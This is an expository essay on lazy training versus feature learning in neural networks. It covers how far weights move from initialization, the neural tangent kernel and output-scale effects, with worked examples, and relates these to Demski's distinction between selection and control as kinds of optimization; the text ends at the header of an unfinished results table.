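# Lazy training, feature learning and how far neural networks move from their initial weights

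## Weights, training and the difference between selecting and steering

A neural network is a function that turns an input, such as a photograph or some text, into an output, such as a label or a guess at the next word. How it does this depends on a large set of adjustable numbers called weights. Training starts from random weights, called the initialization, and changes them in small steps until the network's outputs fit a set of examples.

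Networks differ greatly in how far their weights move during training. In lazy training, a network stays close to its linear approximation at initialization throughout training, and it can fit the examples while its weights barely change. In feature learning, the network's internal computations change substantially. This difference affects how well networks perform on new inputs. It also seems relevant to whether training selects a network from many candidates or steers a single network to its final state.

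### How a network trains

Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026), in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, list four ingredients of a deep learning system: an architecture, data, a task and a learning rule. Researchers can inspect all four, as well as every weight at every moment of training. In their view, deep learning is hard to explain because the interaction between the ingredients is complex.

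The architecture is the function f(x; θ), where x is the input and θ is all the weights. It consists of layers, each of which multiplies its inputs by weights, adds up the results and usually passes the sums through a simple nonlinear function. The hidden activations are the numbers produced by the layers between input and output. The task enters through the loss, a single number that measures how badly the network does on the data. A common choice is the squared loss, which is half the sum of the squared differences between outputs and targets.

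A network with p weights has a p-dimensional weight space, in which every point is one complete network. The initialization is a random point in that space, typically with each weight drawn independently from a bell curve around zero. Gradient descent then repeats one operation. It computes the gradient, which lists for each weight how steeply the loss rises as that weight increases, and moves every weight the opposite way, in proportion to its slope and to a number η, the learning rate:

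θ(new) = θ(old) − η ∇L(θ(old))

A network with two weights is enough to show this. The hidden activation is w₁x, the output is w₂ times that, and the data consist of one example, with input 1 and target 6. At the starting weights, w₁ = 1 and w₂ = 2, the output is 2. This is too low by 4, so the loss, half the squared error, is 8. The slope for each weight is the error times the other weight, which gives −8 for w₁ and −4 for w₂. With a learning rate of 0.1, the weights rise by 0.8 and 0.4, and the output becomes 4.32. A second step brings the output to 5.95 and the loss to about 0.001. The slopes alone determined the direction of each step, without any comparison of the loss at different candidate pairs of weights.

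The full gradient takes a lot of computation on a large data set, so practitioners use stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which estimates the gradient from a small random batch of examples at each step. Both the initialization and the order of the data are then random. An early experiment, *Stuck in a What?* (2016), isolated the effect of data order by training copies of a network from the same initialization with the data shuffled differently. The copies ended far apart in weight space, and every pair was about equally far apart. The same happened when the copies first shared ten passes through the data, enough to bring the training error down to around 1%. All the networks reached zero training error by the hundredth pass, and their weights kept moving afterwards through a flat region of the loss.

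### Hidden features and fixed similarities

In the two-weight network, the hidden activation for the input 1 rose from 1 to 2.2 in two steps. This is feature learning in its simplest form. In a real network, many hidden units respond to different properties of the input, and training can change which properties they respond to. Researchers disagree about how to define feature learning, but Simon and colleagues report that everyone agrees the hidden activations on a given input must at least change from their values at initialization.

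Kernel regression, by contrast, is an older method that has no hidden features to learn. It starts from a kernel, a fixed rule that assigns a similarity to any two inputs, and training chooses only a coefficient for each training point. To predict the target for a new input, the method multiplies the input's similarity to each training point by that point's coefficient and adds up the products.

Suppose two training points have targets 4 and 5, each has similarity 1 to itself, and their similarity to each other is 0.5. Coefficients of 2 and 4 then reproduce both targets, since 2 × 1 + 4 × 0.5 = 4 and 2 × 0.5 + 4 × 1 = 5. A new input with similarity 0.8 to the first point and 0.6 to the second gets the prediction 2 × 0.8 + 4 × 0.6 = 4. If the similarities are badly suited to the task (for example, two photographs count as alike because both have a blue background), training cannot correct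 them, and the only remedy is more data.

If the hidden weights of a network are frozen at their random initial values and only the output weights are trained, the model amounts to kernel regression in which two inputs are similar to the extent that their hidden activations agree. Lazy training also amounts to kernel regression, even though all the weights are free to move. Its measure of similarity, the neural tangent kernel, is computed from the network's gradients at initialization. The *Pre-Strings Lectures on Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describe the result as a fixed kernel that carries information about the loss from training points to test points, whatever happens inside the network, and object that this "cannot be the crux of deep learning". Zhao (2026) makes a milder criticism in *From Approximation to Emergence*, a monograph on deep learning theory, noting that a theorem about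 lazy training may explain why a very wide network converges without explaining feature learning.

### Three ways to measure the distance

The phrase "how far the weights moved" can mean several things, and the two-weight network shows how much they can differ. The table covers two training steps of this network at the learning rate used above and two at twice that rate.

| Learning rate | Step | w₁ | w₂ | Output (target 6) | Length of step |
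|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| either | start | 1.00 | 2.00 | 2.00 | – |
| 0.1 | 1 | 1.80 | 2.40 | 4.32 | 0.89 |
| 0.1 | 2 | 2.20 | 2.70 | 5.95 | 0.50 |
| 0.2 | 1 | 2.60 | 2.80 | 7.28 | 1.79 |
| 0.2 | 2 | 1.88 | 2.13 | 4.02 | 0.98 |

*Displacement* is the straight-line (Euclidean) distance between the initial and current weights, ‖θ − θ₀‖. At the lower learning rate, w₁ has risen by 1.20 and w₂ by 0.70, so the displacement is the square root of 1.20² + 0.70², or 1.39. At the higher rate, it is 0.89.

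*Path length* is the sum of the lengths of all the steps. At the lower rate it is 1.40, only slightly more than the displacement, because the two steps point in nearly the same direction. At the higher rate it is 2.77, three times the displacement, because the first step overshoots the target and the second doubles back. Path length can never be less than displacement, and if the weights returned exactly to their starting point, the displacement would be zero however long the path.

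*Relative distance* is the displacement divided by the length of the initial weight vector, which here is √5, or about 2.24. It is 0.62 at the lower rate and 0.40 at the higher. The ratio is needed because a displacement of 1.39 is hard to interpret without the size of the initial weights. *What a Weight Update Buys* (2026) applies the measure from a different starting point, over windows within the pretraining of a language model, and finds relative changes from 0.10 to 0.92 over windows of 30,000 steps and more.

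*Path Length Bounds for Gradient Descent and Flow* (Gupta, Balakrishnan and Ramdas, 2019) compares the length of gradient descent's path with the straight-line distance from the start to the nearest minimum, for several classes of loss. If the loss is a quadratic bowl, the ratio grows at most like √(log κ), where κ is the bowl's steepest curvature divided by its gentlest nonzero curvature, so making κ a million times larger adds little to the path. If the loss is only known to be convex (free of separate valleys), the paper's upper bound is 2 to the power 4d log d, where d is the number of weights. This is too large to be informative for any real network. The loss of a neural network is generally not even convex, so the length of its training path has to be measured.

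Comparing the two lengths helps show how weights move, and *Dynamical stability and chaos in artificial neural network trajectories along training* (2024) does this for each weight. A weight that drifts at random should travel a long path and end up close to where it began, while a weight that moves steadily in one direction should have a displacement proportional to its path length. In a typical run the two lengths were proportional, and no weights had a long path and a small displacement. The plot covers the weight matrices of a single network, so it illustrates the method but doesn't settle how networks move in general.

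### Demski's distinction

Whether training selects or steers is a question about optimization. Abram Demski, an AI alignment researcher, drew this distinction in his June 2019 post *Selection vs Control*. Eliezer Yudkowsky had earlier proposed measuring optimization by how small a target a process hits within a space of possibilities. Demski objected that "space of possibilities" covers two very different things.

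A selection process can try out the possibilities it chooses among. Demski's model case is simulated annealing, an algorithm that constructs a candidate (one setting of a network's weights, for example), gets a score for it, and repeats this many times before outputting a single choice. The most basic case is a filter that accepts some items and rejects others, but this is a weak form of selection because it makes only one pass.

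The model example of control is a heat-seeking missile, which reads its sensors, adjusts its fins and flies exactly one path. Its success is hard to quantify because all the other paths it might have flown are hypothetical. We can compare a selection process's output with a randomly chosen candidate, but to make a similar comparison for a missile, we first have to decide which alternative flights count.

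Demski has no formal definition and tests several marks, most of which turn out to have exceptions.

- **Access to candidates.** A selection process can construct any candidate at any time, although it may lack the time to construct them all. A controller can realize only one.
- **Perfect feedback.** A search in the textbook sense gets an exact score for whatever it tries, whereas a controller learns the full outcome only when it is too late. But a thermostat with a perfect thermometer is still a controller, and SGD, with its noisy estimates, still strikes Demski as a search. Cost matters too. As an evaluation becomes more and more expensive, a search has to rely less on trying things and more on choosing well, until at infinite cost it can only output one candidate and is purely a controller.
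- **Whether choices change later choices.** A move in a game alters which moves are available next, while a score in a search stays the same whatever the algorithm looked at before. The exception here is the multi-armed bandit, a row of slot machines with unknown odds. Pulling one lever leaves the others as they were, yet Demski counts the problem as control, because every pull pays out or costs real money.
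- **Offline against online.** An offline process may perform terribly for millions of steps as long as the final output is good. An online process has to answer for each result as it comes. Demski finds this the best definition so far and immediately supplies a counterexample: natural selection, surely a selection process, looks more like an online one.

Stochastic gradient descent falls "solidly" on the selection side. In the November 2019 post *The Credit Assignment Problem*, Demski writes that selection, unlike control, has access to an evaluation function. This fits training, which has a loss function. On this view, backpropagation, the standard method for computing gradients in a network, is just an efficient way to do hill-climbing.

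Hill-climbing is a form of local search, which considers only small changes to the current candidate. *Supplement to Why AI Alignment Could Be Hard* gives a tic-tac-toe example that starts with a random strategy, alters a handful of its moves until a new version beats the old one, and repeats. Gradient descent replaces those trial alterations with a calculated direction. *Selection vs Control* counts local search as selection even though it is restricted to nearby candidates, because all the others remain available in principle and the algorithm merely limits itself to a shorter list. Demski describes local search as a controller working inside a search. The controller decides what to evaluate next, and it is a controller because every evaluation uses computing time that it cannot get back. SGD therefore involves some steering even in the account that puts it firmly under selection.

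A controller can also contain a selection process. A chess program acts as a controller in the game, since each move counts and can't be taken back, but it picks its moves by searching through thousands of hypothetical ones. Cases like this lead Demski to allow that selection and control may be two kinds of analysis rather than two kinds of object. In the comments on *Selection vs Control*, one of the researchers whose work on learned optimizers had prompted the post endorsed that reading. Another reader argued that natural selection meets the criteria for selection poorly, because it can only modify organisms that already exist, and how fit an organism is depends on what evolution produced earlier. The objection is fair, and if the standard example of selection fails most of the criteria, then a verdict on gradient descent will depend heavily on which criterion one applies.

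### The inference from distance

Distance in weight space is not among Demski's marks. Someone might add it because it can be measured, while the other marks need interpretation. They would then infer that a network that ends near its initialization was steered there, and that one that ends far away came out of a wide search.

*Overparameterized Nonlinear Learning* (Oymak and Soltanolkotabi, 2018) starts from linear regression with more weights than examples, where infinitely many settings of the weights fit the data perfectly. Gradient descent reaches the one closest to the starting weights, so the start and the data together determine the result. Suppose the output is w₁ + w₂, the target is 6, and the weights start at 1 and 2. Every pair that sums to 6 is a perfect fit. The slopes for the two weights are always equal, so gradient descent raises both by the same amount and arrives at 2.5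 and 3.5, a distance of 2.12 from the start. Every other perfect fit is farther away, such as 4 and 2, at a distance of 3.

They then prove a version for nonlinear models. It requires that, in a region around the initial weights, the outputs respond to changes in the weights neither too weakly nor too strongly, and that this responsiveness stays nearly constant. Gradient descent then reaches a perfect fit, and the length of its path is at most four times the distance to the nearest perfect fit, multiplied by the ratio of the strongest to the weakest response. If that ratio is modest, training goes nearly straight to a nearby solution, which from outside looks like steering toward a target.

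The second half has less support because it assumes that distance in weight space tracks the number of candidates considered, which may not be true. The argument is that a network moving far from its initial weights passes through many different networks, the loss function scores each one, and the final network is therefore selected from a large set. But a long route could be as predictable as a short one, in which case the distance would reflect only how far away the destination was, not how many alternatives were considered. A network could also finish close to its start after a procedure that compared many nearby settings.

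The inference therefore implies two claims that we can test against specific cases. If a network barely moves, its initial weights and the data should determine the outcome, with little sign that alternatives competed. If a network moves far, there should be evidence, beyond the distance itself, of a range of candidates that training could have reached but somehow passed over. The extreme case for the first claim is a network so wide that no single weight has to move noticeably.

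## A very wide network that hardly moves

The width of a layer is the number of hidden units in it. Jacot, Gabriel and Hongler (2018), in *Neural Tangent Kernel*, proved that as the width of every hidden layer grows without limit, training becomes a kernel method whose kernel stays constant throughout. Lee, Xiao and colleagues (2019), in *Wide Neural Networks of Any Depth Evolve as Linear Models*, derived how the weights change in the same limit. The derivation uses little more than the gradient descent rule and the squared loss.

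### Linearizing in the weights

A linear approximation replaces a curve by its tangent at one point. For a network, the point is the initialization θ₀, and the linearized network is

f_lin(x) = f(x; θ₀) + ∇f(x; θ₀) · (θ − θ₀)

The first term is the initial output. The second is the change in each weight times the slope of the output with respect to that weight, summed over all the weights. The slopes are fixed at their initial values. The output therefore depends linearly on the weights, but it can still be a complicated function of x because the slopes are complicated functions of x.

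In the two-weight network, with output w₂w₁x and starting weights w₁ = 1 and w₂ = 2, the linear approximation omits the product of the two weight changes. At input 1, the output has slope 2 in w₁ and slope 1 in w₂, so raising w₁ by 1.6 and w₂ by 0.8 takes the linearized output from 2 to the target of 6. The real output rises to 2.6 × 2.8 = 7.28, the same overshoot as in the first step at the higher learning rate. The excess of 1.28 is the omitted product, 1.6 × 0.8.

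Now let the network train, with steps so small that the weights move continuously (this idealization is called gradient flow). If the training examples are xᵢ with targets yᵢ, the squared loss moves the weights at the rate

dθ/dt = −η Σᵢ (f(xᵢ) − yᵢ) ∇f(xᵢ)

The output on any input x changes at the rate ∇f(x) · dθ/dt. Substituting the first equation gives

df(x)/dt = −η Σᵢ Θ(x, xᵢ) (f(xᵢ) − yᵢ), where Θ(x, x′) = ∇f(x) · ∇f(x′)

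The function Θ is the neural tangent kernel. Each weight has a slope at each input, which is how fast the output changes with that weight. The kernel's value for two inputs is the product of their slopes for each weight, summed over all the weights. It is large when the weight changes that raise the output on one input also raise it on the other, so correcting an error on one training example also moves the outputs on similar inputs in the same direction.

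The equation for the outputs is exact for a network of any size. But the kernel Θ depends on the current weights, so it may not stay a fixed measure of similarity during training. In the two-weight network, its value at input 1 is w₁² + w₂², which more than doubles, from 5 to about 12, over the two steps at the lower learning rate.

### Why the kernel stops changing

Suppose the two-weight network gets n hidden units instead of one. Unit i has an incoming weight wᵢ and an outgoing weight aᵢ, all drawn independently with variance 1, and the output is

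f(x) = (1/√n) Σᵢ aᵢwᵢx

A sum of n random terms with random signs typically has size √n, so the factor 1/√n keeps the initial output from growing with n. It also shrinks the slopes, which at input 1 are aᵢ/√n for wᵢ and wᵢ/√n for aᵢ. The kernel there is the average of aᵢ² + wᵢ² over all the units, and when n is large this average is very close to 2 for almost every random draw.

As before, the initial output is 2 and the target is 6. With a kernel value of 2, the linearized network removes the error of 4 by moving each weight by 4/2 = 2 times its slope. A typical weight moves by 0.02 at a width of 10,000 and by 0.002 at a width of one million. Moving one weight changes the output by an average of 2/n at width n, so the 2n weights together change it by 4 at either width.

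The weights' contributions to the change in output add up because they all have the same sign, since gradient descent moves every weight in the direction that reduces the error. If each weight at width 10,000 instead moved by 0.02 in a random direction, most of the contributions would cancel and the output would typically shift by only about 0.03.

The approximation improves as the network widens. The term that linearization omits was 1.28 in the two-weight network. Here it is 8/n, or 0.0008 at width 10,000, where the kernel goes from 2 to 2.0024. Both layers still learn, and half of the change in the output comes from the incoming weights.

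Jacot and colleagues prove the corresponding result for deep networks with nonlinear units. Their proof adds one layer at a time and bounds together how much a hidden unit's activation changes and how much the weights leading out of it change. Both changes shrink in proportion to 1/√n. The kernel is built from slopes that depend on these activations and weights, so its change also goes to zero. The limiting kernel depends on the depth, the nonlinear function in each unit and the variance of the initial weights, but not on the particular random draw.

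The theorem requires a smooth nonlinearity and errors whose sum over the training period considered stays bounded. Its proof takes the layer widths to infinity one after another. Lee and colleagues give a version in which all hidden layers have the same width n and training uses ordinary gradient descent with a learning rate below a threshold set by the kernel. With high probability, the largest gap during training between the real and linearized outputs on a given input shrinks at least as fast as 1/√n as n grows.

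### The result is kernel regression

With Θ constant, the equation for the outputs has an exact solution. Write r for the vector of initial errors, each a target minus the initial output, and let Θ without arguments stand for the matrix of kernel values between training examples. After training time t, the remaining errors are e^(−ηΘt) r, which goes to zero if the matrix is invertible. The final output on a new input x is

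f(x) = f₀(x) + Σᵢ cᵢ Θ(x, xᵢ), with c = Θ⁻¹r

This is kernel regression, except that the coefficients fit the errors of the initial network f₀ instead of the targets. Averaging over many random initializations cancels the contributions of f₀ and leaves ordinary kernel regression.

Lee and colleagues note that the outputs and the kernel at initialization determine the whole course of training, so it can be calculated without running gradient descent. This fits the first claim about distance well, since initialization allows only one course.

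Two networks trained from different random initial weights agree on the training examples but can differ on other inputs. Lee and colleagues trained 100 networks with three hidden layers of width 8,192 on 128 examples, and the mean and spread of the networks' outputs matched the formulas throughout training.

One of their theoretical results concerns infinitely wide networks in which only the output weights train. After training, the networks' predictions have the same distribution as those of randomly drawn networks that are kept only if they fit the training data. Keeping only the networks that fit is a filter, Demski's weakest form of selection, while training steers each network directly to its final weights. So we may not be able to tell from a collection of finished networks which kind of process produced them. When all the layers train, the two distributions no longer match, and in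 the experiment they were similar but noticeably different.

### What the displacement measures

The same solution gives the distance. Each training example pushes the weights along its own gradient, so the total change in the weights is the sum of the gradients ∇f(xᵢ) multiplied by the coefficients cᵢ. The squared length of that sum is cᵀΘc, because the inner products of the gradients are the entries of Θ. Substituting c = Θ⁻¹r gives

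‖θ − θ₀‖² = rᵀΘ⁻¹r

Consider a model with three weights and two training examples, whose gradients are (1, 1, 0) and (0, 1, 1). The inner product of each gradient with itself is 2 and that of the two gradients is 1, so

Θ = [[2, 1], [1, 2]] and Θ⁻¹ = ⅓ [[2, −1], [−1, 2]]

If both outputs are too low by 1, r is (1, 1) and rᵀΘ⁻¹r is 2/3, so the displacement is its square root, 0.82. The weights change by 1/3, 2/3 and 1/3, and the middle weight changes most because it raises both outputs. If the first output is too low by 1 and the second too high by 1, r is (1, −1) and the displacement is 1.41. The weights now change by 1, 0 and −1. The middle weight stays the same because changing it would reduce one output's error and increase the other's by the same amount.

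The two error vectors have the same length, but correcting the second, (1, −1), requires 1.7 times as much movement, and its errors shrink at a third of the rate. This is because the kernel treats the two examples as substantially similar, while the correction requires their outputs to move in opposite directions. In this regime, displacement therefore measures how badly the required correction fits the kernel, not how many networks were tried.

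A network with a million weights of variance 1 has an initial norm of about 1,000. If its kernel matrix on two examples were the one above, its weights would move as far as those in the model with three weights. The relative distance would be 0.08% for errors of (1, 1) and 0.14% for errors of (1, −1), the largest for any errors of the same total size.

In both cases the weights travel in a straight line, so path length equals displacement. An error on the first example alone, (1, 0), mixes the fast and slow directions, so the path bends a little, with a length of 0.87 and a displacement of 0.82. The linearized network ends at the perfect fit nearest its initial weights, as in the linear regression of Oymak and Soltanolkotabi.

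Real data can make the differences in movement much larger. Jacot and colleagues took 512 images of handwritten digits from MNIST, a standard data set, and used the kernel of a very wide network to find the output patterns that the network learns fastest. The first was nearly the same for every image and had an eigenvalue (the speed of learning along that pattern) of 0.0457. The second and third separated the digits from one another and had eigenvalues of 0.00108 and 0.00078. Displacement is proportional to one over the square root of the eigenvalue, so correcting an error shaped like the second pattern takes about 6.5 times as much movement as correcting an equal error shaped like the first, and about 42 times as long.

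A similar expression appears in theory about performance on new data. *Exact Convergence Rates of the Neural Tangent Kernel* (2019) cites a bound by Cao and Gu on the error of a wide network, in which the main term is the square root of zᵀΘ⁻¹z divided by the number of examples, where z is the vector of training labels. The bound is therefore weaker for labels that would force the weights to move far. Since it is only an upper bound, the network can still perform well when the bound is weak.

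The absolute distance the weights move also depends on how the network is parametrized. Jacot and colleagues draw the initial weights with variance 1 and divide by √n inside a network of width n, and the displacement then stays roughly constant as the width grows. The more common convention draws the initial weights with variance 1/n, and the displacement then shrinks like 1/√n. Lee and colleagues prove that the path length shrinks at the same rate, so the weights do not travel far and then return close to where they started. With suitable learning rates, the two conventions produce exactly the same sequence of functions. An absolute displacement is therefore hard to interpret without knowing the parametrization, but the relative distance each weight matrix moves is the same in both.

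### How closely real networks follow

The theorems describe infinitely wide networks and do not specify how wide a real network must be to behave similarly. Jacot and colleagues compared four-layer networks of width 500 and 10,000, each from ten random initializations. After 200 steps, the kernel of the narrower networks had visibly grown, while that of the wider ones had stayed almost fixed. In a separate test on MNIST, they chose a target that an infinitely wide network would approach in a straight line, and trained networks of width 100, 1,000 and 10,000. The wider networks deviated less from that line. The narrower networks also seemed to learn faster, probably because a growing kernel has the same effect as a rising learning rate.

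Lee and colleagues tested how well the linearized network predicts the training of a real one. They trained a network with five hidden layers of width 2,048 to tell horses from planes, using 256 photographs from the CIFAR-10 data set, and made their predictions from the kernel at initialization. These closely matched the network's outputs, its loss on training and test images, and even the paths of individual weights. Predictions from the infinite-width kernel were less accurate. The kernel of a network of width n differs from the infinite-width kernel by about 1/√n at initialization but changes by only about 1/n during training, so the initial kernel is the better approximation.

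They also measured how far the weights moved in networks with three hidden layers, trained on 128 MNIST images for 131,072 steps. The relative distance fell like 1/√n for the first and last weight matrices and like 1/n for those in between. Both rates would result if the distance each matrix moved did not depend on n, because the initial norms grow with n. A matrix between two hidden layers has n² entries and an initial norm of about n, while the first and last matrices have a number of entries proportional to n and initial norms that grow like √n.

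The most demanding test trained a wide residual network, an image classifier with shortcut connections between layers, on all 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images. Every layer had 1,024 channels (the number of channels is the counterpart of width in networks that scan an image with small filters). Training used SGD with momentum, which carries part of each step into the next. The real and linearized networks again gave similar outputs, losses and accuracies.

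The final root-mean-square gap between the real and linearized outputs shrank as the networks became wider, but grew with the amount of data, which ranged from 32 to 4,096 examples. More data therefore requires more width to keep the gap small. The gap also depends on the loss. With cross-entropy, the usual loss for classification, some outputs keep growing instead of settling at a target, and a network that departs from its linear approximation early can end up far from it.

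Lee and colleagues suggested from these results that "a surprising number of realistic neural networks" might be operating in this regime. All of their experiments used learning rates small enough for training to approximate a continuous flow, and most used networks that were very wide for the amount of data. The experiments show that such networks can stay close to their linearization, but not that practitioners usually train networks this way. The paper also notes that some convolutional image networks do better at finite width than in the infinite limit, which suggests that the limit misses something useful about them. Great width is not strictly necessary for laziness, since multiplying the output by a large factor can produce it in a network of fixed size.

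The theory still has a place as a case that researchers can solve completely. Simon and colleagues, including Jacot, list kernel regression as one of the solvable settings of deep learning and compare such settings to the harmonic oscillator and the hydrogen atom in physics.

### Whether the features change

The change in each hidden unit's activation shrinks like 1/√n, so an infinitely wide network of this kind learns no features under the usual definition. Jacot and colleagues found this "somewhat counterintuitive", because people generally assume that hidden layers are meant to learn good representations. They explain, as in the example above, that the individual changes vanish but their combined effect on the output does not.

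St-Arnaud, Carvalho and Farnadi (2025), in *Revisiting the Neural Tangent Kernel*, dispute the conclusion. They argue that the features belong to the hidden layer as a whole, so one should measure the length of the change in the whole activation vector. If n activations each change by about 1/√n, that length does not go to zero as n grows. They also prove that the inner product between the last hidden layer's activations on two different inputs changes during training, and conclude that "infinite width does not imply static features".

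Much of this disagreement is about what to divide by. In Jacot and colleagues' parametrization, the activation vector starts with a length that grows like √n, so a change of fixed length becomes negligible in comparison, and the angle between the activation vectors of two inputs stays the same in the limit. Their inner product also changes negligibly relative to its initial size, which is proportional to n, because the change does not grow with n. St-Arnaud and colleagues do not divide by the width. They also describe the last hidden layer as staying finite while the other layers grow, and a finite layer can change.

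Their experiment is harder to interpret. They trained a two-layer network at two widths on a subset of text8, a standard text dataset, and measured how much the last hidden layer changed, averaged over inputs.

| Change in the last hidden layer | Width 10,000 | Width 30,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Length of the change in the whole layer | 4.90 | 10.56 |
| Largest change in a single unit | 0.096 | 0.138 |
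| Layer change divided by √width | 0.049 | 0.061 |

St-Arnaud and colleagues report the first two rows, and the third follows from the first by division. They interpret the small values in the second row as agreeing with the theory that single units barely move. But the theory predicts that tripling the width should reduce the typical change in a unit by a factor of about 1.7, and both the typical and the largest change rose. Either these networks were not close to the infinite-width limit, or the training differed between the two widths in a way that affected how far the units moved. The measurements show that hidden activations change in very wide networks, but they are weak evidence about the limit, where the proof that each unit's activation stops changing still holds.

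## The same network made lazy or not by its output scale

Multiplying a network's output by a large number can make it lazy even if it isn't wide. Chizat, Oyallon and Bach (2018) named lazy training in *On Lazy Training in Differentiable Programming* and traced it to this multiplier, the output scale α. They showed that essentially any model whose output varies smoothly with its weights trains lazily if its initial output is close to zero and α is large enough.

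### One weight at three scales

One example is a model with a single weight w and output α(w² − 1). The weight starts at 1, so the initial output is 0 for every α. The target is 1, and fitting it exactly requires w² = 1 + 1/α. The linearized output, 2α(w − 1), reaches the target when w has risen by 1/(2α).

| α | Displacement | Displacement of the linearized model | Gap between the two | Rise in the output's slope |
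|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.414 | 0.500 | 0.086 | 41% |
| 10 | 0.0488 | 0.0500 | 0.0012 | 4.9% |
| 100 | 0.00499 | 0.00500 | 0.000012 | 0.5% |

The fit is perfect in every row. At α = 1 the slope changes so much during training that the tangent is a poor approximation, while at α = 100 it hardly changes. Between the last two rows, the displacement shrinks about tenfold and the gap about a hundredfold. The formula for displacement in a wide network, the square root of rᵀΘ⁻¹r, gives the same 1/α scaling. Multiplying the output by α multiplies every gradient by α and the kernel Θ by α², so correcting the same error takes 1/α as much movement.

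With small enough steps, gradient descent steadily increases the weight in all three cases until the output reaches the target. The weight moves 83 times as far at α = 1 as at α = 100, but gradient descent doesn't try more alternatives along the way.

The zero initial output is essential. If the output were αw², it would start at 100 for α = 100, and the weight would have to fall from 1 to 0.1 to reach the target. One way to start at zero is to train f(x; θ) − f(x; θ₀), which subtracts the initial network's output and has the same slopes with respect to θ as the original network.

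The step size also has to change with α. At α = 100 the kernel starts at 40,000 instead of 4, so a learning rate that works at α = 1 would far overshoot. Chizat and colleagues therefore divide the loss by α². The same weights still minimize the loss, and the errors shrink at roughly the same speed at every large α.

### Why a large scale produces laziness

Any network follows its linearization closely at first. To find out when this lasts until training stops, Chizat and colleagues compare the fraction by which one small gradient step reduces the loss with the fraction by which it changes the network's derivative (the slopes of its outputs with respect to all its weights). If the loss falls much faster than the derivative changes, the network can fit the data while its linear approximation is still accurate.

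For the squared loss, this holds when the following quantity is much smaller than 1:

κ = ‖f(θ₀) − y‖ · ‖D²f(θ₀)‖ / ‖Df(θ₀)‖²

Here y is the targets, Df is the derivative, and D²f is the second derivative, which measures how fast the slopes change as the weights move. The initial error divided by the size of the slopes is roughly the distance the weights have to move. The second derivative divided by the slopes is the relative change in the slopes per unit of distance. Their product, κ, estimates the relative change in the slopes by the time the network fits the targets. In the one-weight model, κ is 1/(2α), or 50% at α = 1 and 0.5% at α = 100, close to the actual rises in the table. (This κ is unrelated to the curvature ratio in the path length bounds of Gupta and colleagues.)

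Multiplying the output by α multiplies both derivatives by α, so κ falls like 1/α as long as the initial error stays bounded. A small κ guarantees laziness, but training can also be lazy when κ is large.

The theorems cover gradient flow on smooth models with zero initial output. Over a fixed training time, the displacement shrinks at least as fast as 1/α, and the distance between the real and linearized weights shrinks at least as fast as 1/α². The gap between the two models' outputs shrinks only like 1/α, because α multiplies the outputs. The constants in these bounds can grow exponentially with the training time in general, though for the squared loss the bound on the output gap grows only with the square of the number of steps.

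A bound for unlimited training time also requires a strongly convex loss, such as the squared loss, and a model with enough weights to adjust every training output independently. The weight gap is then of order log α/α². The bounds extend to inputs outside the training set, so a very lazy network also generalizes like its linearization.

Larger initial weights can have the same effect as a larger α. In a simple network with q layers and no added constants, multiplying every weight by λ multiplies the output by λ^q, so starting with weights λ times as large is equivalent to multiplying α by λ^q. If we write the one-weight model at α = 100 in terms of v = 10w, its output is v² − 100, and v moves from 10 to 10.05. It moves ten times as far as w, but the relative distance is 0.5% for both.

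Width also affects laziness through the output scale. Suppose a network with one hidden layer adds up the contributions of m units and multiplies the sum by α(m). If every contribution changes by δ in the helpful direction, the output changes by mα(m)δ, so a fixed change in output needs a δ of about 1/(mα(m)). The required δ shrinks as the network widens if the multiplier is 1/√m, as in the previous section, but stays the same at any width if the multiplier is 1/m, so the hidden units still have to move. This is why infinitely wide networks can still learn features in the mean-field limit, which uses the 1/m multiplier.

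### A student network and its teacher

To test whether laziness hurts performance, Chizat and colleagues used a task whose correct features they knew. A teacher network with three hidden units produces the targets, and a larger student network trains on them. Both use rectified linear units (ReLUs), which leave positive inputs unchanged and otherwise output zero. In most of the experiments, the student's units come in pairs with the same incoming weights and opposite outgoing weights, so the initial output is zero. The standard deviation τ of the initial weights sets the scale. Because the student has two layers, raising τ from 0.1 to 2 has the same effect as multiplying α by 400.

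With two-dimensional inputs, 15 examples and 20 student units, the training loss fell close to zero at both scales. The student's units moved far and aligned with the teacher's three directions at τ = 0.1, but moved only slightly and did not align with them at τ = 2.

In a larger version of the experiment, with 100-dimensional inputs, 1,000 examples and 50 units, the test loss rose with τ and then levelled off at the loss of the linearized model. Stopping early often helps kernel methods generalize, so the researchers also recorded the lowest test loss during training to check whether the lazy students did worse only because they had trained for too long.

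They then separated the effect of width from that of scale by training students of up to about 1,000 units with each of the two multipliers. The test loss of wide networks stayed fairly close to zero with 1/m, but with 1/√m the students became lazy as they widened and generalized poorly.

In 2026, Simon and colleagues reproduced the two-dimensional experiment with 200 student units and varied the output multiplier directly, multiplying the sum over the units by α/200. At α = 0.1, the weights grew substantially and clustered around the teacher's directions. At α = 30, the weights barely moved while the loss fell. The 1/√m multiplier corresponds to an α of about 14 at this width, so their lazy student had roughly twice that scale.

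### Too few weights

If a model has too few weights to fit everything, lazy training still converges, but Chizat and colleagues prove only that it reaches a local minimum. Weights farther from the start may have a lower loss.

Suppose the one-weight model has a second training example, on which its output is α(w³ − w), and the targets for the two examples are −1 and 1. At the starting weight of 1, both outputs are 0 and both have slope 2α, so the gradients from the two examples cancel. At α = 100 this is a local minimum, so the weight stays there and the loss stays at 1. Near w = −1, the slopes have opposite signs, so the model can fit both targets almost perfectly. At w = −0.995, its outputs are −1.00 and 0.99.

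Chizat and colleagues saw the same problem in a 50-unit student trained on a continuous supply of new inputs, which no finite network is sure to fit. The student did well at small τ and ended with a high loss at large τ. At intermediate scales, the loss was still falling slowly when training stopped. A search across distant regions of weight space could have found the better solutions, but the lazy student stayed near its initial weights, as we would expect from the first claim about distance.

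### Image classifiers from standard to lazy

Chizat and colleagues also trained VGG-11, a convolutional network with 11 layers of weights, on CIFAR-10. They used eight scales, from the ordinary α = 1 to α = 10⁷. All the runs lasted 70 passes through the data and started from the same learning rate, which at every scale gave the best test accuracy of the rates tried. Training diverged at this rate when α was below 1.

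Accuracy dropped significantly as α rose, then levelled off. To judge how lazy the networks were, the researchers measured how often a ReLU's state (on or off) for a given test image was the same before and after training. They take agreement near 100% as a strong sign that the network behaves like its linearization, though it doesn't measure how far the weights moved.

A second experiment tested whether widening the lazy networks would improve them. VGG-11 got eight times as many channels per layer, and ResNet-18, a residual network, got seven times as many. At α = 10⁷, the average share of unchanged ReLU states was 100%, so these networks are listed as linearized in the table. The table's last two rows show published results for linear classifiers that use fixed features, either random or designed by hand.

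| Model | Training accuracy | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
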